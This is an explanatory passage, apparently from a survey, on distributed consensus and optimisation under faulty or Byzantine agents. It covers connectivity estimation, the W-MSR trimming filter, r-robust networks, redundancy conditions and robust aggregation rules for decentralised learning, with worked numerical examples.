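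**Algebraic connectivity** is harder to estimate. Agents can work it out by averaging, because after enough rounds only the slowest-fading pattern of disagreement is left. The three sensors started 7 below, 5 above and 2 above their mean. Their deviations were −3, 0 and 3 after one round and −2, 0 and 2 after two. The second round multiplied each deviation by 2/3, which equals 1 − λ₂/3, so λ₂ is 1. This method is called *power iteration*. In practice the agents must keep subtracting the mean and rescaling the pattern, or it would shrink until rounding errors hid it. Both steps need network-wide averages.

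Yang, Freeman and colleagues, in *Decentralized Estimation and Control of Graph Connectivity in Mobile Sensor Networks*, run the averaging for these two steps alongside the iteration. Each agent stores only five numbers, including its own entry xᵢ in the pattern. It can estimate λ₂ in two ways. The first is to divide the sum of its differences from its neighbours by xᵢ. Sensor A gets (−2 − 0)/(−2) = 1, but sensor B gets 0/0. In a simulation with five agents, this estimate jumped whenever an agent's entry came close to zero.

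The second way uses the average of the squared entries, which the rescaling holds at 1 − k₂λ₂/k₃, where k₂ and k₃ are the strengths of the iteration and the rescaling. In the simulation all five agents found the correct value, 0.83. Yang and colleagues prove that the iteration finds the right pattern from almost any start if k₃ is larger than k₂ times the largest Laplacian eigenvalue, which is also a global number. Agents that know n can choose k₃ above n(n − 1)k₂, but this is very cautious and magnifies errors. For 100 agents, any error in the average of the squares becomes 9,900 times larger in the estimate of λ₂.

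*Distributed Estimation and Control of Algebraic Connectivity over Random Graphs* (2013) adapts the iteration to links that fail at random. In all of these methods, averaging is slow when λ₂ is small, so the agents wait longest for the estimate when the network is closest to splitting.

### Estimating everyone's state

Agents may need to know what all the others are doing, not just one number. For this purpose, Cao and Yin design *observers*, which are running estimates of states that an agent cannot measure directly. Each agent estimates the states of the whole group.

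In a line of robots A, B and C, robot A corrects its estimate of its own state using its own measurements. It predicts the states of B and C with a model of how they behave, and pulls these predictions towards B's estimates. The strength of this pull adapts by the same kind of law as the gains above, so A does not need to know λ₂.

A does not know how B and C are steering, and a pull proportional to the disagreement fades as the disagreement closes, so it can no longer cancel a steady unknown push. Cao and Yin therefore add a second pull, which has the same strength however small the disagreement is. Its gain rises until the pull outweighs the unknown steering, which must be bounded. They prove that every agent's estimate then converges to the true state of the whole group, provided that links are two-way and connect everyone.

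In a second version, only one agent has to measure its own state. The others measure differences from their neighbours and also need to know how those neighbours are steering. A third version doesn't need the steering information, but its gain has to be chosen from the whole graph, which puts it back on rung 4.

Even the first version requires more than rung 1. Every agent must have a model of every other agent and know its own place in a common numbering. Messages are also longer. If 100 drones estimate one another's positions and velocities in three dimensions, each sends its neighbours 600 numbers, compared with one in plain averaging. In return, the agents can do much more than reach agreement. In Cao and Yin's simulations, artificial swarms imitated sheepdogs herding sheep and honeybees following a dance to find their way.

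### Knowing when to stop

An agent cannot conclude that the group has finished just because its own value has stopped changing, since information from distant agents may not have reached it yet.

Agents that know an upper bound D on the diameter can check whether the whole group agrees to within a tolerance. Every D rounds, each agent records its current value as both the highest and the lowest it has seen. For the next D rounds, it exchanges these two numbers with its neighbours, keeping the highest high and the lowest low. All agents then hold the same two numbers, whose difference is the spread of the group at the start of the check. Averaging never increases the spread, so if the difference is below the tolerance, all agents can stop in the same round.

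Suppose the line of four, with starting values 0, 4, 8 and 20, is to stop when the spread is below 0.5, which first happens in round 17. With D = 3, one check starts in round 15, when the spread is 0.71, and the next starts in round 18, when it is 0.37. The agents therefore stop in round 21, when the second check ends. If they used too small a value of D, they could get different results from the same check, and some would stop while others continued.

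In *Distributed Computation of Exact Average Degree and Network Size* (2022), the agents repeatedly compute maxima to elect a leader and to decide when to stop. They pass whole numbers to randomly chosen neighbours. As in push-sum, the leader starts with different numbers from the other agents, which lets them compute the exact size of the network.

In optimisation, agents need more than agreement before they stop. Two agents that both start at 0 already agree, although the optimum is at 5. With gradient tracking, the agents can also pass the largest absolute value of their gradient estimates through the network. The average of the estimates always equals the average gradient, so if this largest value is close to zero, the average gradient is too. In the example, agent 1's estimate is 0 at the start but agent 2's is −10, so both agents correctly continue. Unlike the spread of values in averaging,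 these estimates can grow again during the check, so the agents should store the values they hold when it starts and return those if it succeeds.

The agents still need a way to choose D. The diameter is at most n − 1, so agents with unique names can get a safe D by counting themselves exactly, and they know when the count is done. Nameless agents can estimate n from the minima of random draws and double the result. With 100 draws, the chance that the doubled estimate is too low is less than one in a trillion once the minima have reached everyone. However, the agents cannot tell when that has happened without a bound on the diameter, and an agent on a long ring that stops early counts only the agents near it. This obstacle is behind Itai and Rodeh's proof that nameless agents on a ring cannot reliably find n and then stop.

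## Agreement with faulty or hostile neighbours

The methods so far rely on every agent following its rule. A single agent that never changes its value pulls all the others to that value, as sensor C did in the first section. Suppose agent 4 on the line of four stays at 20, while agents 1 to 3 keep averaging from 0, 4 and 8. After 20 rounds they hold 14.7, 15.8 and 17.6, and after 50 rounds all three are above 19. If agent 4 held 1,000 instead, the others would converge to 1,000.

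An agent can also do harm by lying only once. If agent 4's true reading is 4 but it starts from 20 and then follows the rule, the group settles on 8 instead of 4. The other agents cannot notice, because only agent 4 knows its reading. Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022), in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches*, conclude that no method can guarantee an exact average, or any other exact function of everyone's starting values, if one agent may be hostile. Most defences therefore aim only to make the *normal* agents, those that follow the rule, agree on a value between the lowest and highest of their own starting values.

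### Kinds of bad agent

- A *crashed* agent stops updating and sending messages.
- A *stubborn* agent keeps its value fixed, like agent 4.
- A *malicious* agent may change its value in any way but sends the same value to all its neighbours. This fits radio broadcasts, and robots that observe each other with cameras.
- A *Byzantine* agent may also tell different neighbours different things, which is possible when each link is a separate cable or channel.

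The theory usually assumes that malicious and Byzantine agents may know the whole network and every agent's value and rule, and that they may plan together. A guarantee against such agents also covers ordinary faults, such as a broken sensor.

No defence works if most agents are bad, so each guarantee assumes a limit F. In the *F-total* model, the whole network has at most F bad agents. In the *F-local* model, no normal agent has more than F bad neighbours. If agents 1 and 4 on the line are both bad, agents 2 and 3 each have one bad neighbour, so the attack is 1-local but 2-total. In a large network, an F-local attack can involve far more than F agents.

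### The classical limits

Suppose an agent wants to know the value of another agent two hops away and hears it through two intermediaries. If one reports 2 and the other 7, the agent cannot tell which is lying. With a third intermediary, it can trust the majority if at most one of the three is lying. To tolerate F malicious agents, it needs 2F + 1 routes that share no intermediate agent. The *connectivity* of a network is the smallest number of agents whose removal splits it. By Menger's theorem, this is also the number of such routes guaranteed to exist between any two agents, so the network needs a connectivity of at least 2F + 1.

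A Byzantine agent can tell different neighbours different things, so an agent that reliably learns what a neighbour told it still does not know what that neighbour told the others. The group then also needs at least 3F + 1 members, so three agents cannot cope with one Byzantine agent. The proof is an indistinguishability argument like those in the section on the limits of local information. Suppose that some rule always brings the normal agents among A, B and C to agreement, on 0 if they all start with 0 and on 1 if they all start with 1. Six agents are placed on a ring in the order A, B, C, A′, B′, C′. The first three start with 0 and the last three with 1, and each follows the rule as if it were in a group of three.

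1. B and C receive the same messages as they would in a group of three where A is Byzantine and behaves towards B like the real A and towards C like A′. They both start with 0, so they choose 0.
2. A′ and B′ receive what they would if C were Byzantine. They both start with 1, so they choose 1.
3. C and A′ receive what they would if B were Byzantine, so they must choose the same value. But C has chosen 0 and A′ has chosen 1.

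No such rule can therefore exist. The same argument covers 3F agents, if each letter stands for a block of F agents.

Both limits can be met. Pirani and colleagues describe a method for malicious agents in which the agents keep averaging, with almost any weights, and record what they see. An agent with at least 2F + 1 separate routes from every non-neighbour can work out all the starting values after at most as many rounds as there are agents. In their example with six agents, agent 4 secretly adds −8 and then −12 to its updates. Agent 1, which sees only its own values and those of its three neighbours, tests each possible culprit against its record, finds that only agent 4 fits, and recovers all six starting values.

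To do this, agent 1 must know every link and weight in the network, which is more than any level of information described in the first section provides. The computation also grows quickly. With 100 agents, up to five of them hostile, there are about 75 million groups of five to test. Methods that pass on messages along separate routes need much the same knowledge of the network, because an agent has to know which routes share an intermediary.

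These results also assume that agents act in common rounds, so that a missing message reveals a crash. In an *asynchronous* network, messages may take any length of time, so an agent cannot tell a crashed neighbour from a slow one. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic rule can then guarantee that the agents reach a common final decision, even if only one agent may crash and none lies. Agents can avoid this limit by making random choices, or by bringing their values closer and closer together without declaring a final decision.

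### Discarding extreme values

In the 1980s, computer scientists who studied this weaker goal, *approximate agreement*, found a much simpler defence. Each agent ignores the most extreme values it hears and averages the rest. The best-known version for networks is *W-MSR*, short for "weighted mean-subsequence-reduced". In every round, each normal agent does the following:

1. It receives its neighbours' values and sorts them.
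2. It discards the F highest values. If fewer than F are higher than its own, it discards only those that are.
3. It treats low values in the same way, discarding the F lowest, or only those below its own if there are fewer than F.
4. It takes a weighted average of its own value and those that remain. Equal weights will do.

Suppose F is 1 and an agent with value 10 receives 4, 9, 12, 13 and 50 from its neighbours. It discards 4 and 50 and moves to the mean of 9, 10, 12 and 13, which is 11. If the fifth neighbour had sent a million instead of 50, the result would be the same.

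Apart from the number F, an agent needs only its neighbours' values to run the filter. It does not try to identify which neighbours are faulty or hostile.

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries*, proved that under this filter no normal agent ever leaves the range of the normal agents' starting values, whatever the network looks like. Let M be the highest value any normal agent currently holds, and suppose some normal agent uses a value above M. That value must come from a hostile neighbour. The filter discards the F highest values above the agent's own, so F other neighbours must have sent values at least as high, and they must be hostile too. The agent would then have at least F + 1 hostile neighbours, but the filter assumes at most F. Normal agents therefore average only values no higher than M, so their new values cannot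 exceed M either. The same argument in reverse shows that they cannot fall below the lowest normal value.

1. The neighbour that sent this value must be bad, because no normal agent holds a value above M.
2. The agent discards the F highest values and did not discard this one. So F other neighbours sent values at least as high.
3. These F neighbours must also be bad. The agent therefore has F + 1 bad neighbours, which contradicts the assumption that it has at most F.

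Every value the agent uses is therefore at most M, and so is their average. The highest normal value never rises, and by the same reasoning the lowest never falls. The argument depends only on what one agent receives, so it also covers Byzantine neighbours.

This guarantee covers only safety, so the agents may never agree. On the line of four with F = 1, agent 2 holds 4, hears 0 and 8, discards both and stays at 4. Agents 1 and 3 also discard everything they hear, so agent 4 no longer has any influence, but the other three stay at 0, 4 and 8 for ever.

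### Two triangles that never agree

The line is poorly connected, but the filter can also fail on a network that meets both classical limits, even when no agent is faulty or hostile.

A network consists of two triangles of agents, with each agent in the first linked to a different agent in the second. It has six agents, and at least three would have to leave to split it, so the classical limits allow for one Byzantine agent. The agents in the first triangle hold 0, those in the second hold 10, and F is 1.

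An agent in the first triangle receives 0, 0 and 10. It discards 10, the only value above its own, and stays at 0. An agent in the second triangle receives 10, 10 and 0, discards 0 and stays at 10, so the values never change. Without the filter, equal weights would halve the gap between the triangles in every round, and all six agents would converge to 5.

Making the groups larger does not help. If two groups of 50 agents are each fully linked inside, and every agent also has one partner in the other group, the network's connectivity is 50. The filter with F = 1 still prevents the two groups from agreeing, because every agent discards what its partner sends.

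Each agent's caution is reasonable given what it knows. An agent in the first triangle sees one 10 and two zeros whether its partner is lying or the whole second triangle holds 10. To tell these cases apart, it would have to learn that the other members of its triangle also have partners at 10.

### Robust networks

An agent can move away from its group only if it receives enough outside values that some remain after filtering. LeBlanc and colleagues express this condition as *robustness*. A network is *r-robust* if, for any two non-empty groups of agents with no members in common, at least one group has a member with at least r neighbours outside that group. The two groups need not include every agent. In the two triangles, no agent has more than one neighbour outside its triangle, so the network is only 1-robust.

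The companion property, *(r, s)-robustness*, also counts how many such members there are. For any two separate non-empty groups, look for the members with at least r neighbours outside their own group. At least one of these statements must be true:

- Every member of the first group qualifies.
- Every member of the second group qualifies.
- At least s members of the two groups together qualify.

With s = 1 this is the same as r-robustness. The filter's guarantees are:

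| Bad agents | Condition on a fixed network | What it means for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| F-local, malicious or Byzantine | (2F + 1)-robust | Enough |
| F-local, malicious or Byzantine | (F + 1)-robust | Necessary |
| F-total, malicious | (F + 1, F + 1)-robust | Necessary and enough |

Pirani and colleagues note that for any F there are 2F-robust networks on which the filter fails, so the robustness required by the first condition cannot be lowered. LeBlanc and colleagues report that Nitin Vaidya and others independently found the exact condition for F-total Byzantine agents.

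(2F + 1)-robustness is enough for the normal agents to agree. One group of normal agents has values in the top half of their current range, and another has values in the bottom half. By robustness, one of these groups has a member with at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside the group. Suppose it is the top group, since the other case is symmetric. At most F of these neighbours are bad, so at least F + 1 are normal agents with lower values. The member discards at most F lower values, so it uses at least one value below the top group's and moves down. With suitably shrinking margins, the argument can be repeated until one of the groups is empty, so the range has shrunk.

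**Why (F + 1, F + 1)-robustness is necessary.** A network without this property contains two disjoint groups in which at most F members in total have F + 1 or more neighbours outside their own group, and each group has at least one member with fewer. Suppose the members with F + 1 or more outside neighbours are the attackers, and they never change their values. One group starts at 0, the other at 10, and all other agents start in between. Each remaining member of the two groups receives at most F values from outside its group and discards them all, so the two groups never agree.

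The guaranteed convergence is very slow, as in the spread argument in the section on averaging. With N normal agents and no weight below α, LeBlanc and colleagues show that the range is multiplied by at most 1 − α^(N−1)/2 over N − 1 rounds. For ten normal agents and α = 0.1, this guarantees that the range shrinks by only one part in two billion over nine rounds.

### The filter at work

Five agents are enough to withstand one attacker. Agents A and B have links to everyone, and C, D and E form a line. This network has nine of the ten possible links and is 3-robust. Agent B is stubborn and sends 100 to everyone, and F is 1:

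| Round | A | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 8.67 | 6.67 | 8.67 | 9 |
| 3 | 8.78 | 8 | 8.78 | 8.83 |

The range falls from 12 to 0.83 in three rounds, although the general bound guarantees less than a 2% reduction. With the filter, the four agents settle on 8.8, whereas plain averaging would have taken them all to 100.

The four normal agents' starting values averaged 6, so the result is still far from the true average. Agent C's reading of 0 was honest, but A and D discarded it because it was the lowest value they received, and they kept discarding C's value in every later round.

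An attacker can also influence the result from inside the permitted range. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated a network in which the agent with the most neighbours tried to pull the others, which started between 0 and 1, to the value 2. It succeeded when the others used plain averaging but failed when they used the filter, which slowed agreement because it ignores some links in each round. The researchers note that the attacker could still have steered the group within the range from 0 to 1.

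### What the filter costs

A guarantee that the result lies within the range of the normal agents' starting values may be good enough for sensors that measure the same temperature. It is much weaker for agents that need a total or a count, or that hold very different values. If the normal agents start at 0 and 1,000, a result of 990 satisfies the guarantee even if their exact average is far from 990.

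Someone has to choose F, the bound on the number of attackers, in advance, and the guarantee fails completely if F is too low. If F = 1 and both A and B in the network of five keep sending 100, C, D and E each discard one of the two values and average in the other, so they end at 100. Setting F too high can prevent agreement even when nobody attacks, as in the two triangles, which reach agreement with F = 0 but not with F = 1.

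In an r-robust network, every agent has at least r neighbours, so the condition for F-local attacks requires each agent to have at least 2F + 1. A large grid cannot guarantee agreement against a single attacker, even if its opposite edges are joined. It can be cut straight into two bands so that no agent has more than one neighbour in the other band, which makes it only 1-robust. Many sensor networks resemble such a grid and share this weakness.

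The condition also limits how many hostile agents the guarantee can cover. No network of n agents is more than n/2-robust (rounded up), so a (2F + 1)-robust network needs at least 4F + 1 agents, compared with 3F + 1 under the classical limit. A dense enough network can withstand more malicious agents, which cannot tell different neighbours different things. With 13 agents, the filter can be guaranteed to handle up to three Byzantine agents among each normal agent's neighbours, or up to six malicious agents.

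**Positions and other lists.** Robots choosing a meeting point must agree on two or three coordinates. They can filter each coordinate separately, but the result is then only guaranteed to lie in the smallest box around the normal robots. If these stand at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), the box includes (10, 10), which is well outside the triangle they form. Pirani and colleagues explain that each robot can stay inside the triangle by moving towards a *safe point*, which lies among the normal robots whichever F of the observed robots are bad. In d dimensions, such a point exists if the robot considers at least (F + 1)(d + 1) positions. For one bad robot, that is six positions in a plane and eight in space.

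### Building robust networks

A designer who can choose the links does not need a dense network if F is small. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that a network stays (r, s)-robust when a new agent joins and receives values from at least r + s − 1 existing members, whichever they are. Giving each new agent 2F + 1 links therefore preserves either condition in the table above. Starting from the five agents in the example, 100 agents can withstand one attacker in every neighbourhood with 9 + 95 × 3 = 294 links, compared with 200 in the grid and 4,950 in the complete network. For F = 10, the same method needs a core of 41 agents and 1,869 links in all.

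If new agents prefer to link to agents that already have many links, the network becomes scale-free, like those in the section on network structure. Such networks can therefore be robust against lying agents, even though they break up easily when they lose their hubs.

*r-Robustness and (r, s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (Usevitch and Panagou, 2017) gives a design for networks with one-way links, in which the agents form a ring and each receives information from the k agents before it. The network is k/2-robust (rounded up) at any size, so withstanding one attacker per neighbourhood requires k = 5.

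The reason is easy to see. For any two groups, there is a place on the ring where a member of one group, say i, is followed by a member of the other, say j, with only agents from neither group between them. Agent j hears k agents:

1. Agent i, if it is close enough for j to hear, and any agents between i and j are all outside j's group.
2. The agents further back that j hears are also heard by i. Each of them is outside i's group, outside j's group, or outside both.

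Each of the k agents is therefore an outside neighbour of i or of j, so at least one of the two has k/2 or more outside neighbours. The drawback is that news travels slowly, taking 20 rounds to go all the way round a ring of 100 agents with k = 5.

*Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (Lee and Panagou, 2024) finds the fewest links a network needs for the highest possible robustness. A network of 2r − 1 agents needs at least 3r(r − 1)/2 links to be r-robust. Linking r − 1 agents to everyone and joining the other r in a tree achieves this minimum. The network of five above is the case r = 3. With 13 agents and r = 7, the minimum is 63 of the 78 possible links, and in simulation the normal agents reached agreement despite up to three malicious neighbours each. For large networks, the minimum approaches three quarters of all possible links, so maximum robustness always takes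 many links. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (Lee and Panagou, 2025) extends the designs to (r, s)-robustness.

### Checking a network that already exists

When a network's links are already in place, its robustness has to be checked. The obvious method is to go through every pair of non-overlapping groups of agents, but there are 966 pairs for seven agents, about 7 million for 15 and more than 420 billion for 25. Checking whether a network is r-robust is coNP-complete, and no fast general method is known for problems in that class.

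Usevitch and Panagou (2019), in *Determining r- and (r, s)-Robustness of Digraphs Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, turned the search into a standard optimisation problem. They write a group as a list, with 1 for each member and 0 for everyone else, and multiply it by the Laplacian to get each member's number of neighbours outside the group. For the first triangle in the example, the list is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the product is (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1), so each member has one outside neighbour. A solver looks for the two groups that make the largest such number as small as possible.

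Solvers of this kind raise a lower bound on r step by step, so a designer who only needs 3-robustness can stop as soon as the bound reaches 3. In Usevitch and Panagou's tests on 16,800 random networks of 7 to 25 agents, the solver always found the highest r within 1,000 seconds. When it also had to find s, it ran out of time on 62 networks, all with at least 21 agents and many links. Computers can therefore check the robustness of a small team of robots, but these tests give little evidence about networks of hundreds.

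Algebraic connectivity, λ₂, gives a quick but cautious estimate of robustness for two-way networks, since a network is at least λ₂/2-robust (rounded up). Olfati-Saber's rewired small-world network of 1,000 agents has a λ₂ of 3.3, so it is at least 2-robust. The condition for one attacker per neighbourhood is 3-robustness, so the estimate doesn't show whether this network meets it. Agents can estimate λ₂ themselves, as the previous section described, but they do so by averaging, which a hostile agent can distort. In practice a designer who knows the whole network has to check the condition in advance, even though the agents need only local information to run the filter.

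### Getting by with fewer links

Several groups have looked for ways to relax these requirements, usually by giving agents a little more information.

Moving robots may never form a robust network at any moment. According to Pirani and colleagues, they can still reach agreement if the links that appear within each period of bounded length together form a (2F + 1)-robust network. The robots have to remember the values they heard earlier in the period. The condition on the links resembles the joint connectivity condition for plain averaging.

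Suppose that agents in the two triangles also relay their neighbours' values. An agent in the first triangle then hears of one 10 directly from its partner and of two more through the other members of its triangle. These three reports have no sender or relay in common, so one bad agent can falsify at most one of them. The agent can safely conclude that at least one normal agent holds 10, and move towards that value. However, relaying makes messages longer and requires each agent to know the links around it up to two hops away. If agents relay values across the whole network, they need a complete map of it, as in the classical methods.

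**Trusted agents.** If the agents know that one member of the second triangle is reliable, for example because it has better protection, its partner in the first triangle never discards the reliable agent's value. The partner moves towards 10, the other two members of its triangle follow, and all six agree. This works only while the trusted agent really is secure.

**Detection and compensation.** Agents can also check whether a neighbour follows the rule. On the line of four, agent 4 hears only agent 3. If agent 3 knows this, it can calculate that agent 4 should move from 20 to 16 in the first round. When agent 4 announces 20 again, agent 3 detects the violation and can cut the link. Agent 3 gained 4 units from agent 4 in the first round, so it also subtracts 4 from its value. The three normal agents then have a total of 12 and settle on 4, the exact mean of their own starting values, which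 the filter could not have given them.

Agent 3 has to know all of agent 4's neighbours and what they sent. On a denser network, agent 3 would also have to hear those neighbours directly or rely on others to report their values truthfully. An agent that lies about its starting value and then follows the rule still escapes detection.

Lee and Panagou (2025) point out that detection and reputation methods need much more computation than the filter. Time-varying links, trusted agents, relaying and isolating detected attackers, they note, only lower the robustness a network needs, so its structure still matters. The next section explains how the same filter can protect agents that are minimising a shared cost. The section on hostile members among language-model agents covers how well such groups resist bad information.

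## Distributed optimisation with hostile neighbours

On the line of four, agent 3 could expose agent 4 because it knew everything agent 4 had heard and could work out what agent 4's next value should be. This check fails in optimisation. In decentralised gradient descent, an agent's next value also depends on the slope of its cost function, which no other agent knows. If agent 4 keeps returning to 20, it may be lying, or it may have a steep cost function with its minimum at 20.

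*Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes* (Sundaram and Gharesifard, 2016) proves that, in a network without a defence, a single agent that holds its value fixed makes all the others converge to that value if its messages can reach them, directly or through other agents. This holds whenever the step sizes shrink to zero, as they must for decentralised gradient descent to reach the exact optimum. As the steps shrink, each agent's own cost has less influence on its value, while the influence of averaging stays constant.

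### A false cost that looks real

Suppose four agents are all linked to one another, and agent i has the cost (x − aᵢ)²/2. Agents 1, 2 and 3 have their optima aᵢ at 1, 2 and 6, so their total cost is lowest at x = 3. Agent 4 behaves as if its optimum were 15, so the total for all four is lowest at (1 + 2 + 6 + 15)/4 = 6.

The right answer is 6 if agent 4 really has this cost, and 3, the best value for the other three, if it is lying. The messages are the same in both cases, so any method gives the same answer in both. A method that finds 6 when nobody is hostile must therefore be wrong when agent 4 lies. Agent 4 could bring the group to 100 by pretending that its optimum is 391.

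Sundaram and Gharesifard prove this in general for convex costs with bounded slopes. If a method always finds the optimum when all agents are normal, a single hostile agent can move the result to any value and stay undetected. It only needs to use a false cost whose slope at that value cancels the combined slope of the other agents' costs. A method that resists such agents must therefore sometimes miss the optimum when all agents are normal.

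### What the trimming filter guarantees

Sundaram and Gharesifard add a gradient step to the trimming filter. After discarding the extreme values and averaging the rest, each agent moves down the slope of its private cost with a step that shrinks over time. They prove that the normal agents agree under the same robustness conditions as in the previous section. Their shared estimate ends up between the lowest and highest of their private optima. Above the highest optimum, every normal agent's gradient step lowers its estimate, and the filter keeps hostile values from raising it.

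The four linked agents meet the condition for tolerating one malicious agent. If agent 4 claims an optimum of 15, everyone discards its value as the highest. Agents 2 and 3 also discard agent 1's value as the lowest, so agent 1 influences nobody. The group settles at 4, where the costs of agents 2 and 3 balance.

| Optimum that agent 4 claims | Result without the filter | Result with the filter | Best value for agents 1 to 3 |
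|---|---|---|---|
| 391 | 100 | 4 | 3 |
| 15 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 0 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 3 |

The filter limits the damage from large lies but can make a small lie worse, as the last row shows. Agent 4 can also choose any result between 1.5 and 4 by keeping its own value fixed at that number.

A malicious agent can even keep the group from settling. In an example by Sundaram and Gharesifard, three of five linked agents have their optimum at 0, a fourth has its optimum at 9, and the fifth is malicious. While the fifth agent copies the majority, the three agents discard the fourth agent's value as the highest, and the group drifts to 0. When the fifth agent switches to a value above the fourth agent's, the three discard that value instead and count the fourth agent's again. With equal weights, the group then moves towards about 2.5. By alternating between these two behaviours, the malicious agent keeps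 the others moving back and forth for ever, although they stay in agreement.

Some error is unavoidable for any method that keeps the result within the range of the normal agents' optima. Suppose 75 agents are all linked to one another, and 25 others are each linked to three of the 75, with no two sharing a neighbour. The 75 have their optimum at 0 and the 25 at 20, so the best value is 5 if all 100 are normal. But each of the 75 has only one neighbour among the 25, so under the 1-local model the 25 could all be hostile. The only safe answer would then be 0, and because the 75 cannot tell the two cases apart, the method must choose 0 in both. The error depends on the size of the largest group that could be hostile without breaking the F-local limit. In a complete network this group has only F members, and in sufficiently dense random networks its share of the agents tends to zero as the network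 grows. Finding its size in a given network is NP-hard.

These results cover costs in a single variable. With more variables, the point that minimises the total cost need not lie between the agents' individual optima. For example, x² + 9y² is lowest at (0, 0) and 9(x − 1)² + (y − 1)² is lowest at (1, 1), but their sum is lowest at (0.9, 0.1), well off the straight line between those two points.

### Exact answers from overlapping costs

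The liar in the four-agent example succeeds because nobody else has information about agent 4's cost. If the agents' costs overlap enough, the group can do without the information that a liar withholds or falsifies. In *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, Gupta and Vaidya (2020) prove that a method can find the exact optimum of the normal agents despite F Byzantine ones if and only if the costs satisfy *2F-redundancy*. This means that the total cost of any n − 2F normal agents is lowest at exactly the same points as the total cost of all normal agents.

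Suppose four sensors are locating an object in a plane, and each can measure only one line through it. The object is at (3, 4). Three sensors correctly report the lines x = 3, y = 4 and x + y = 7, and the fourth falsely reports x − y = 2. Here n − 2F is 2, and any two correct lines cross only at the object, so the condition holds. The three correct lines meet at (3, 4), while the false line crosses them at three different points. Only (3, 4) lies on three of the reported lines, so it must be the object's location.

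Three sensors are too few if one of them reports a false line. If the lines are x = 3, y = 4 and x − y = 2, each pair crosses at a different point, and any of the three could be false. The proof that 2F-redundancy is necessary works the same way. If n − 2F normal agents cannot distinguish between two points, F hostile agents can support the wrong one while the remaining F normal agents support the right one, and there is no way to tell which group is hostile.

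The general method of Gupta and Vaidya collects every agent's complete cost function, looks for n − F agents such that all subgroups of n − 2F of them share an optimum, and returns that optimum. This requires a trusted server, or a complete network in which fewer than a third of the agents are bad. It also takes a great deal of computation, because with 100 agents, up to ten of them bad, there are about 17 trillion groups of 90 to consider.

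Gupta, Doan and Vaidya (2020), in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy*, give a much simpler method that needs no server. Each agent keeps an estimate that is optimal for its own cost, such as a point on its own line, and repeats three steps:

1. It sends its estimate to all others.
2. It discards the F estimates that are furthest from its own.
3. It moves towards the remaining ones, then back to the nearest point that is optimal for its own cost.

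They prove that the agents reach the exact optimum, but only on complete networks and only if the share of bad agents is small. Let μ be the largest curvature of any normal agent's cost, and λ the smallest curvature of their average cost. The proof requires

F/(n − F) < (1 − √(1 + λ/μ))²

Since λ is never larger than μ under redundancy, the guarantee always requires that fewer than 15% of the agents be bad. For sensors whose lines point evenly in all directions, λ/μ is 1/2, and the guarantee for one bad sensor needs at least 21 sensors instead of four. *Byzantine fault-tolerant distributed set intersection with redundancy* (2024) extends the study of redundancy to networks that are not complete, and treats the task as finding a point common to all the normal agents' sets of optima.

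In machine learning, redundancy holds automatically when all agents' data come from the same distribution, as *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) notes. When the agents' data differ, it holds if the data of any n − 2F normal agents are enough to find the best model. Noise can break this redundancy, because noisy lines no longer meet at a single point. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) therefore aims for a result within a distance ε of the optimum. According to *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021), an approximate form of redundancy is necessary and sufficient for this.

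Gupta and Vaidya also give a weaker guarantee that does not require redundancy, provided no cost is ever negative. Their method computes the minimum total cost for each group of n − F agents and chooses the group with the smallest minimum. In the four-agent example, it rejects agent 4's claim of 15 and returns exactly 3. If agent 4 claims 1.5 instead, the method chooses agents 1, 2 and 4 and returns 1.5. This leaves out agent 3, whose optimum is 6, but the guarantee allows it because it covers all but F of the normal agents.

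### Training models together

In *decentralised learning*, every agent has its own data and its own copy of a model, for example an image classifier. The agent's cost is the model's error on its data. The agents use decentralised gradient descent with noisy gradients, and average after the gradient step instead of before it. To resist hostile neighbours, they replace the average with a *robust aggregation rule*. Wu, Chen and Ling (2022), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*, compare many such rules. Three of them work as follows:

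- The *trimmed mean* handles each number in the model separately. It discards the F highest and F lowest values received and averages the rest with the agent's own.
- *Iterative outlier scissor* (IOS) removes whole models. The agent calculates the weighted average of all models, including its own, discards the received model furthest from that average, and repeats this F times. It then averages what is left.
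- *Self-centred clipping* removes nothing. The agent measures how far each received model is from its own and shortens any difference that exceeds a set radius before averaging.

Suppose an agent's model is a single number, 10. Three normal neighbours send 9, 11 and 12, and a hostile one sends 30. The agent uses equal weights, F is 1 and the clipping radius is 2.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
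| Plain average | (10 + 9 + 11 + 12 + 30)/5 | 14.4 |
| Trimmed mean | (10 + 11 + 12)/3 | 11 |
| IOS | (10 + 9 + 11 + 12)/4 | 10.5 |
| Self-centred clipping | 10 + (−1 + 1 + 2 + 2)/5 | 10.8 |

IOS gives exactly the average of the normal agents' values here because the hostile value is far from the rest. If the hostile neighbour had sent 12.5, the agent would have discarded the 9 instead.

Both the trimmed mean and IOS need a value for F. IOS also uses Metropolis weights, so agents must exchange their degrees, and hostile neighbours can lie about theirs. Wu and colleagues suggest first running a separate method that can map the network even when some agents lie. Clipping needs a radius, which is hard to set. El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, point out that only someone who knows which neighbours are hostile can calculate the radius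 in one well-known proof.

### Two requirements for a good rule

Wu and colleagues compare each rule's output with a weighted average over the normal agents alone, which no agent can calculate because it does not know which agents are normal.

**Contraction.** The output must be close to that average. Let D be the largest distance between the average and any normal model included in it. The rule has *contraction constant* ρ if its output is always within ρD of the average, whatever the hostile neighbours send. Rules that return a median have ρ above 1 and can fail even without an attacker. Suppose each agent in the two triangles of the previous section hears two members of the other triangle instead of one. An agent holding 0 then sees three zeros, including its own, and two tens. The median is 0, so the agent never moves, and neither do the agents holding 10.

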